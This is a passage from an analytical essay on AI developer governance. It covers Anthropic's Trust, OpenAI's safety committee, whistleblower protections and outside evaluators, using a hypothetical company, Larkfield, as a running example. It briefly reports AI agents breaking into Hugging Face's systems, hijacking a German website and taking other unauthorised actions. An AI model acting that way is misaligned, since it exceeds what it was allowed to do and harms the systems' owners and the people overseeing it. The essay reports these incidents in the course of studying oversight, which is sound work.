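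Ninety days may be too long to wait if a rule is causing harm, for example by forcing Larkfield to publish details that would help an attacker. In such an emergency, the outside body could waive the wait for one named change, with the waiver expiring after 90 days. Management should not be able to declare an emergency alone.

The amendment clause also has to apply to changes to itself. Otherwise the chief executive could delete the notice period with immediate effect and loosen every threshold the next day. Putting the clause in the company's charter would protect it further. Even then, if the outside body's members owe their seats to the chief executive, they would probably agree to a weakening the chief executive asked for.

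## Giving someone other than the chief executive the power to stop

Even if Larkfield's founder tightens every threshold and locks the amendment clause, the next chief executive can still tell the engineers to release the model. Good wording lets other people prove that the order breached the framework. To prevent the release, someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive needs a decision right, meaning the recognised authority to approve, delay or stop training, internal use or release.

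When leadership changes, who has the final say matters more than how the framework is worded, because a new leader reads the old text differently. At Larkfield, the successor's reading of "meaningful" help prevailed only because the successor had the final say. A committee that the successor didn't choose would have had less reason to interpret that vague word conveniently.

A designer should ask who appoints any such guardian, who can remove it, what it sees, what it can stop, who pays it and who can abolish it. A bad answer to one of these questions can make the guardian useless even if the other answers are good. For example, an absolute veto is no use if the chief executive picks the committee that holds it, and even a fully independent committee can't stop a release it learns about only afterward.

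### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It has five classes of stock, three of which carry no economic rights and exist only to assign votes. The details below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

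| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, which also decides three of the seven board seats |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
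| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. The trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement.

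With four of seven directors, the Trust has a strong hold on the board but much less control over any particular model. The prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only through its directors. Even the board's role is uncertain. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit mandate giving the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model.

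Suppose a future chief executive of Anthropic dismisses the risks and wants to release such a model. The trustees would have to find out, then persuade their four directors to outvote the other three and order the chief executive to stop. This could take one meeting if those directors already agree with the trustees, but weeks if they don't and the trustees have to replace them first. For comparison, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning about its abilities.

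Getting information may be the slowest step for trustees. Under the 2023 arrangements, they can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company supplies the Trust's resources on the same terms. A chief executive who thinks the tests are a waste of money might sincerely consider the staff time needed to explain them an unreasonable expense.

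The Trust has one advantage over a committee with a veto. The board selects the chief executive, so trustees who take the risks seriously can use their majority to keep a dismissive leader from getting the job.

That majority depends on filling the seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's pre-listing charter, reports that in early October 2026 one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, and under that charter the chief executive broke ties. The vacancy had therefore moved the deciding vote from the Trust to the chief executive, whom the Trust is meant to check. A vacancy also undid the protections of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

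### The founders' share

The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven co-founders directs the 50.1% vote. Four people can therefore decide how it is cast. If no majority agrees, the 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes are for a proposal and the founders are deadlocked, it passes with 70% of the whole vote, and the investors have in effect decided it.

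The founders' share can remain in place after they give up most of their financial stake. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The share disappears only once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

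According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board then splits into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. With seven directors, one group would have three members and the others two, so no single annual election could replace a majority. This would slow a buyer who wanted to take over the company and scrap its safety work. It would equally protect sitting directors who had come to dismiss the risks, unless the Trust used its power to remove those it had elected.

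### Who can overrule the Trust

In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained more seats. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

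The charter protected the Trust better than that description suggested. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found in 2024 that changing the Trust's clauses required the approval of 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. If that rule still applies, six of today's seven directors would have to approve a change. The Trust chose four of the seven, so at least three of its choices would have to agree.

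The charter that loops examined in October 2026 had no clause letting other shareholders override the Trust, and it required the Trust's consent to convert the Trust's special share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished. A separate voting agreement, which might restrict the Trust's choice of directors, was also unpublished. Outsiders therefore could not tell who could abolish the Trust, although this affects how much its other powers are worth.

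The listing seems to have shifted the power to overrule the Trust again, this time from the investors to the founders and staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Outside investors have at most 49.9% of the votes in a general vote, so they can't outvote the founders even if they all agree.

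That is probably an improvement while the founders take the risks seriously, but it is less reassuring later, because whoever runs the company also hires its employees. At Larkfield, the two researchers who cared most about testing resigned within months of the successor's arrival. If a staff vote had been the last safeguard, its two most reliable supporters would have left before anyone needed it.

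### OpenAI's foundation and committee

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director. Under a memorandum OpenAI signed that month with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

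This is the most useful power that either company has given a guardian. The committee can halt a release without showing that the model crossed a threshold, so a chief executive gains nothing by interpreting the threshold conveniently. However, the explicit power to halt applies only to releases. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was unreleased, so the committee would have had to rely on its more general power over safety procedures to prevent the break-in.

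Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive, or someone designated instead, makes the decision to release, and that this decision stands unless the committee steps in.

A committee would stop many more dangerous releases if its consent were required than if it only had the power to halt them. Suppose it hears about 60% of dangerous releases in time and votes to stop 70% of those. With a power to halt, it stops 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of dangerous releases. If no model could go out without its written consent, it would also hold back the 40% it hadn't heard about, for a total of 82%. Requiring consent would delay harmless models too, until the committee had considered them, but it would give the chief executive a reason to brief the committee quickly. Under a power to halt, a chief executive who wants to avoid trouble has a reason to tell the committee as little as possible.

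The foundation's weak point is its lack of independence. Most of its directors also sit on the board of the commercial company, and the nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also has a financial incentive not to delay releases. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the foundation's stake would lose $2.6 billion. Anthropic's Trust would lose nothing from a similar drop in Anthropic's value, because its share has no economic value. OpenAI has taken some precautions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

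OpenAI's arrangement looks harder to abolish than Anthropic's, because changing the memorandum involves a public official as well as the company. That protection lasts only as long as the official wants to keep it. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms should the company's structure make it hard to list its shares at a good price (Gioino 2026, *Harvard Law*).

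### Companies without a guardian

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter count only three firms that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other AI developers leave that power with their founders. Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, give their chief executives extra voting power. If Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk decided that the risks were negligible, any directors who objected would be opposing the person with the most influence over whether they kept their seats.

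Shareholder pressure is a poor substitute for the power to stop. Activists spent years trying to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted each time. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Those claims came long after the products were in use, which would be too late for a model that can help someone make a weapon.

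### The November 2023 reversal

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. Four days later Altman was returning, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The directors had every right to make their decision, and no court overturned it. It failed because the people the company needed in order to function would not cooperate. Had the directors held out, they might have kept control of a company with very few staff. A power to stop can fail this way when the people needed to carry it out want to keep going.

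People disagree about how far this was a test of safety oversight. An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. Fried nevertheless sees it as a warning to guardians. He thinks the directors who cared most about safety achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since they lost their seats and several safety-minded researchers later left.

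Dismissing a popular chief executive is about the most disruptive thing a board can do, and OpenAI's directors gave staff only a vague reason for dismissing Sam Altman. Holding back one model for two months because of a named test result is much less disruptive, and employees can judge the reason for themselves. A guardian whose only real power is dismissal will hesitate to use it, so it also needs smaller powers. Anthropic's Trust has a milder form of this problem, because its main formal power is to change the directors.

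The reversal was at least visible, so customers, regulators and the press knew within a week that the board could not enforce its decision.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades, any disagreements stayed private.

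In 2021 the independent board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever objected. US states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response, and Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week. Over the following months Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value, though it isn't certain that the boycott caused all of that loss.

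Ben & Jerry's independent board tried to end sales of the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the board by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell there, and the board lost any say over those sales. Unilever later replaced Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, after a political dispute, and said it had "informed" the board. Jerry Greenfield, one of the brand's two founders, quit during the public quarrel. Unilever then spun off its ice cream businesses, so the board could no longer harm it. By June 2026, Fried and Reiter were calling the arrangement a spectacular failure.

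That verdict is fair for the last few years, but the board lasted more than twenty, and it failed over a political question on which its mission gave it very wide discretion. An AI guardian with a narrower job, such as withholding consent from models with bad test results, would have fewer chances to start a dispute nobody foresaw.

Unilever's methods are more worrying because an AI company could copy them. A chief executive who can't release a model might license it to a partner that can, or move the research into a new subsidiary outside the framework. Anthropic's charter partly covers this. According to loops, the company must notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. Notice is useful only if the trustees can react in time, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gave the notice period for share transfers as five calendar days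 in 2024. Requiring the Trust's consent would be safer.

### Capture and succession

Guardians are as open to capture as government regulators, and one route to it is the hope of a job.

In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that the Trust had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee. But other trustees now know that management may have a senior job for them, and a future chief executive could use that prospect to influence them. A rule that trustees can't work for the company until, say, three years after leaving would remove the temptation, though it might also put off some good candidates.

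Lack of expertise is another route to capture, because people who can't evaluate a test result have to trust whoever explains it. When Anthropic listed, the Trust's members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Stubbs in particular should be able to follow a statistical argument, but the members might still struggle to judge the claim if a chief executive's own testers told them that a dangerous result was an artefact. Christiano, who has the relevant background, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

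Letting guardians elect their successors keeps the chief executive from appointing them, but it also preserves the majority's views. With one-year terms, three trustees out of five could decline to renew the other two and choose like-minded replacements, so a Trust that became dismissive of the risks could stay that way. Longer terms that end in different years would slow this down, but they would also make it harder to remove a trustee who had stopped paying attention.

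Delay in filling seats has been a more ordinary problem. In 2024 AI Lab Watch complained that the Trust had not replaced two trustees who had left months before, and in October 2026 the Trust again had two open seats until Stubbs took one. The simple remedy is to have an outside institution, named by the founder, fill any seat the guardians haven't filled by a deadline.

### Whether guardians have too much power

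Fried complained that Ben & Jerry's independent directors "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the cost to Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Frazier similarly calls giving five people so much responsibility at Anthropic "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Guardians can be wrong, and a halt might keep a useful medicine from patients or leave the lead to a less careful rival.

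One answer is that without a guardian, the power to stop lies with the chief executive, or with founders who control the votes, and they are no more accountable to the people a dangerous model would hurt than a guardian would be. This is a reason not to hold guardians to a higher standard than chief executives, but it doesn't justify giving them unlimited authority.

Fried's own solution is an override for investors. He praised Anthropic's version in June 2026, before the founders' share existed, because he expected guardians who feared removal to "back off" from anything investors strongly opposed. This is a serious defect for a framework because the dangerous release that a guardian most needs to stop is likely to be profitable, which is when investors would be most inclined to use their override.

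It seems better to let someone remove guardians for neglecting or abusing their job, but not for making an unpopular decision. Anthropic's trust agreement does something similar by letting the company, and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, enforce the trust's terms. AI Lab Watch first feared that this was a loophole, but an independent person then told it that the 
provision is normal under Delaware law and matters only if the trustees break the rules.

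Limiting what guardians can do also makes them less dangerous. A committee that can only refuse consent can't order the company to build anything or boycott anyone. An open-ended refusal would give it nearly that much power, since it could demand almost anything in return for lifting the refusal. The committee should therefore have to give reasons for refusing and reconsider at fixed intervals. Larkfield's founder might settle on the following terms.

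| Question | Larkfield's safety committee |
|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Its five members choose their successors, and at least two must have run safety tests. A named university fills any seat left empty for 60 days |
| Who can remove a member? | An independent arbitrator, for neglect or misconduct only |
| What does it see? | Every test result, on the day the chief executive gets it |
| What can it stop? | No major model goes to customers or general staff use without its written consent. It must publish its reasons for refusing and reconsider every 90 days |
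| Who pays it? | A fund that the founder sets up in advance. Members own no Larkfield shares |
| Who can abolish it? | Nobody without outside consent and 90 days' notice. Its powers also cover any model that Larkfield sells, licenses or moves to another company |

Under these terms the successor could still replace the head of the advisory group in February, but this would matter much less. In April the inconclusive biology results would reach the committee and the chief executive on the same day, and the model would not be released until at least three committee members agreed.

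The chief executive could still order the engineers to release the model. Larkfield can make that order harder to carry out by building its release system to require a digital key that only the committee holds. An engineer who might agree to ignore a letter from the committee would then have to break into the company's own system.

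## Getting evidence out when management prefers silence

The committee that Larkfield's founder designed can withhold its key from a dangerous model, but it relies on people who work for the chief executive to report the test results. If they keep quiet or pass on only half the results, the committee will approve a dangerous model in good faith. A breach will likewise become visible only if somebody who knows about it can safely report it.

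### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for a legislature to supervise agencies that know more than it does. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, for example through audits and hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to spot violations and complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators sensibly preferred alarms. On patrol, legislators spend a lot of time on conduct that bothers nobody, whereas complaints direct them to violations that voters care about, and other people do most of the monitoring.

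That argument assumes that victims notice the harm. A pensioner whose cheque doesn't arrive will complain, but the people endangered by Larkfield's April model will notice nothing until someone uses it to make a weapon. Only employees, contractors and outside evaluators could raise an alarm in time, and the chief executive can dismiss or shut out most of them. An AI company therefore needs more patrolling than McCubbins and Schwartz would recommend for a government agency.

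Inspectors need to be able to recognise a weak test, see the original records, and choose what to examine. Suppose a developer runs 40 evaluations a year and carries out four only as a formality. An inspector who examines ten at random has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one of the four. If management picks the ten, it can leave out all four.

An alarm needs a person who notices something wrong, a safe way to report it, and a recipient who can act on it.

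### Channels for staff

An anonymous hotline is the usual first step. OpenAI already had an "integrity hotline" in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and mentioned it in reply to an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who wanted a "right to warn" about AI. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their objection that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. Their letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked for an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.

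Anonymity gives less protection in a small team. If only three people at Larkfield saw the inconclusive biology result in April, anyone who reads a report describing it can narrow the author down to those three. An outside recipient can protect the author by keeping the details confidential and using the report only to decide what to inspect. This works best if the recipient already makes random inspections every month, because the chief executive then can't tell whether a report prompted a particular visit.

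Aviation separates the people who receive reports from the people who punish. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

Going to the board is not always safe either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that the company's human resources department officially warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays this account, which comes from Aschenbrenner alone. If it is accurate, OpenAI's staff could get into trouble for informing the people meant to supervise management. A framework can prevent that by naming in advance the people staff can report to and stating that staff never need permission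 to contact them.

Agreements that buy employees' silence can make any reporting channel useless. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman said that in May 2024 OpenAI had removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. Under such clauses, someone leaving with $2 million in options could have lost them by speaking out. A ban on these clauses should cover severance and stock agreements as well as employment contracts, since a leader who dismisses the risks would look for a document the ban doesn't cover.

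Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, since a report might explain how to make a weapon or reveal an unpatched security flaw. Letting staff speak freely to a short list of trusted recipients addresses most of this concern, and it is easier to defend than a general right to publish.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the people who might report on a frontier developer.

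| | What SB 53 provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Contractors and most other engineers |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Careless work that breaks no rule |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Outside evaluators, journalists and the public |
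| Internal channel at large developers | Anonymous, with monthly updates to the person reporting and quarterly reports to officers and directors | The chief executive sees reports that don't accuse them |
| In court | If the report contributed to a punishment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | The employee has to sue, and may be out of work meanwhile |

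The act also bars contracts that would prevent these reports. Because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, a tester at Larkfield could safely report a skipped test if the framework named that test. Vague drafting weakens this protection as well as the framework itself. The successor broke no clear rule in the first year, so a tester would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that the April model posed a specific and substantial danger, which is hard when the complaint is that nobody tested it properly.

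Federal law adds little that is specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. In October 2026, ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) still described Congress as inactive on AI. Securities law covers part of the gap. An employee who thinks a company has misled investors about its safety work can report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But if the company openly said it had stopped safety testing, the employee would have nothing to report, because the company would not have misled investors about it.

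### How often reporting works

Evidence from other industries suggests that employees catch a lot that official overseers miss. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Report to the Nations* (2024), which also covers smaller frauds, tips uncovered 43% of 1,921 cases, and about half of those tips came from employees.

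Employees who report misconduct often suffer for it. Of the whistleblowing employees Dyck and his colleagues could identify, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These were named people in major scandals, so the figure probably overstates the risk of an ordinary report. But in a 2020 survey by the Ethics and Compliance Initiative, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, which the survey defined broadly.

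Legal protection has not always helped much. The legal scholar Richard Moberly examined the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects staff who report fraud at listed companies. Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of those that reached a hearing. Some of the claims were surely weak, but Moberly also blamed narrow readings of the law. SB 53 may produce better results because it puts a heavier burden of proof on the company, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar one.

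Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose wrongdoing. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The New York City Council is considering a similar reward for AI whistleblowers, who would receive part of the fines that companies pay for breaking the law. However, a half-hearted safety test leaves little evidence that would stand up in court, unlike financial fraud, which leaves invoices and bank records.

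### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why on social media. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his explanation drew more than 100 million views within days and that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same bill. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that one House Democrat called for urgent action.

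On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in human extinction. He appeared voluntarily, while the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner testified under subpoena, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent staff. SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court.

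Coxon got more attention than any hotline could have given him, but nobody can check a forecast about humanity against a company's framework to show that the company broke it. His claim that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and that staff no longer check it very carefully, is much more useful to an inspector. An evaluator could sample a hundred code changes and see who reviewed them.

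His case also shows how narrow SB 53's protections are. A pre-training researcher would probably not count as someone responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents, and the law doesn't protect disclosures to the public. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". A city council can offer them confidentiality, but it can't restore their careers if they lose them for speaking out.

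### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

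The three gave their side a week later in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak about less monitorable model designs, and say the leak damaged their own work. They say Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on. Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep models monitorable. They say board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove that access. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

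Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI rejects this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

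By 9 October OpenAI had not disclosed what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke. Nobody had established whether it tolerated the same conduct from other staff, which would be one of the better tests of its explanation. A company may have good reasons not to publish personnel files, and giving an outsider confidential material without clearance can be a serious offence even when the motive is good. But a company that wanted to punish researchers for helping an evaluator could issue the same statement. The public evidence does not show which happened here.

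Whatever the answer, colleagues who can't tell what the three did wrong are safest telling evaluators less. SB 53 may not reassure them. METR is not on the act's list of recipients, so the act's protection for disclosures probably did not cover those conversations, even if Korbak's account is entirely correct.

Larkfield could reduce this problem by writing down, before any incident, what staff may share with a named evaluator and who approves sharing anything else. Whenever the company dismisses someone on the testing team, the safety committee should also get the reasons in writing and hear that person's reply. This would deter retaliation, and it would also help the company if the dismissal were justified.

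### Evaluators who depend on the company

METR's investigation was among the most open any AI company has allowed, and it shows how much outside scrutiny still relies on goodwill. The terms in the table come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| | What OpenAI and METR did | What a dismissive leader could do |
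|---|---|---|
| Time | Planned two days on site; OpenAI then invited the team back twice, making six | Not invite them back |
| Scope | OpenAI chose the dates and left out its own investigation and planned remedies | Choose dates that miss the worst of it |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, more than OpenAI first supplied | Supply the first batch and stop |
| Money | No fee, but roughly $400,000 of free model use | Offer a large fee, or withdraw the free use |
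| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Redact the main finding |

The extra visits mattered because OpenAI provided a fuller set of data after the investigators pointed out gaps in their second report to the company. Even evaluators who take no fee can be reluctant to lose access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR needs good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

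Platformer noted that OpenAI had no duty to publish as much as it did. After OpenAI and METR had both reported, Representative Casar's office complained that neither had released the task prompt given to the models, and that OpenAI had not said whether it had found every unauthorised action the models took.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) helps show how much the source of an auditor's pay matters. It describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution.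 AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so evaluators would be drawn from only a handful.

The company can also narrow what evaluators do. OpenAI has described having outsiders review its methods instead of running their own evaluations, because the worst-case experiments needed infrastructure that few others have. This division of work is reasonable when the company is honest, but reviewers can't detect a test the company deliberately ran badly unless they can repeat part of it.

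Management can end an outside evaluator's access. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify cutting off METR, and urged the company to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Management can also have good reasons to tighten the terms. In August OpenAI announced a review of third-party testing that covered internet access, credentials and stop conditions, and risky tests need such rules. A framework can allow for this and still discourage management from withdrawing access. Larkfield's contract could let the evaluator announce on the same day that it had lost access. Any model without a current outside evaluation would count as over the threshold, so the chief executive could change evaluators but not go without one.

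### Making silence informative

An evaluator or employee bound by confidentiality may be unable to reveal a problem but can still decline to say that there is none. Some internet companies used this approach to signal that they had received secret government orders. Reddit stated in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received a certain kind of national security request. The next year's report omitted the sentence, and readers inferred that it had since received one. METR's report opens with a similar statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text notes. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding a major finding, METR would have had to drop or change that statement.

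A missing statement is stronger evidence that a company has stopped the work when honest companies rarely miss one. Imagine 1,000 companies that owe a statement each quarter, of which 100 have stopped doing the work. Of those 100, 40 fail to produce the statement and 60 sign it anyway. If 2% of the 900 honest companies (18) miss the deadline by accident, 40 of the 58 missing statements, or 69%, come from companies that have stopped. If 20% of honest companies missed the deadline, that share would fall to 18%. A signed statement is weak reassurance in either case. Even at the 2% rate, about 6% of the companies that sign have stopped the work, compared with 10% of all companies.

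The simplest way to get evidence out is to require a report on a fixed date, whatever happened in the period. Larkfield's October report came six weeks late, but the framework had set no date, so the delay proved nothing. A fixed date also makes it harder to stay silent about awkward events. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about researchers' suggestion that the company had known by June that its agents had hijacked a German website. The office also asked why OpenAI had not disclosed such incidents. If the researchers are right, a quarterly list of incidents due on 1 July would have forced OpenAI to include the hijacking, miss the deadline or publish something false.

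A leader who dismisses the risks could publish reports on time that say almost nothing. Specifying what each report must contain makes that harder. Larkfield's redrafted framework already requires the report to include every run of every test. The report could also give the hours staff spent on testing, so that readers could see them fall from 900 to 60. To check whether the chief executive had invented the figures, an evaluator could compare a random sample with the original logs.

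Larkfield could also require the head of testing to sign a quarterly statement that the team ran every named test and that nobody asked it to change or withhold a result. The statement would expire after 100 days, and no new model could go on sale without a current one. The statement should contain facts rather than opinions about the risk.

Management could easily get round this by appointing a head of testing who will sign anything, or by keeping the signatory uninformed. Larkfield's chief executive could send complaints to the legal department, so that the head of testing could truthfully report having heard none. Naming the signatory makes a replacement visible, and requiring a second signature from a researcher the testers choose makes it harder to keep the signatories uninformed. A statement with softened wording, such as an added "to the best of my knowledge", should count as missing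 until the safety committee has spoken to both signatories.

Resignations also provide information, but usually no one collects it. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether the company's Preparedness team still existed in July. A rule could require Larkfield to notify its safety committee within five days whenever a tester leaves, and the committee would offer that person a private interview. In the successor's first year, the committee would have learned of three departures by the end of the summer, when two of the posts were still empty. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the notices would justify asking questions but not drawing conclusions.

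A chief executive could avoid these questions by persuading testers to move to product work instead of leaving, or by offering a generous settlement to anyone who skipped the interview. The duty should therefore cover changes of role as well as departures, and settlements should not be allowed to restrict contact with the committee. The committee could also keep its own list of the eight researchers and call a few each quarter to ask what they had tested that week.

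## Attaching consequences from outside the company

Larkfield's head of testing can refuse to sign a false statement, and an evaluator can announce that it has lost access. Neither does much to deter a chief executive who can tolerate bad publicity. For a breach to be expensive, somebody outside the company needs the power to fine it, sue it or stop doing business with it. Statutes can create that power, and so can contracts with customers, insurers and lenders.

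### How a voluntary document becomes law

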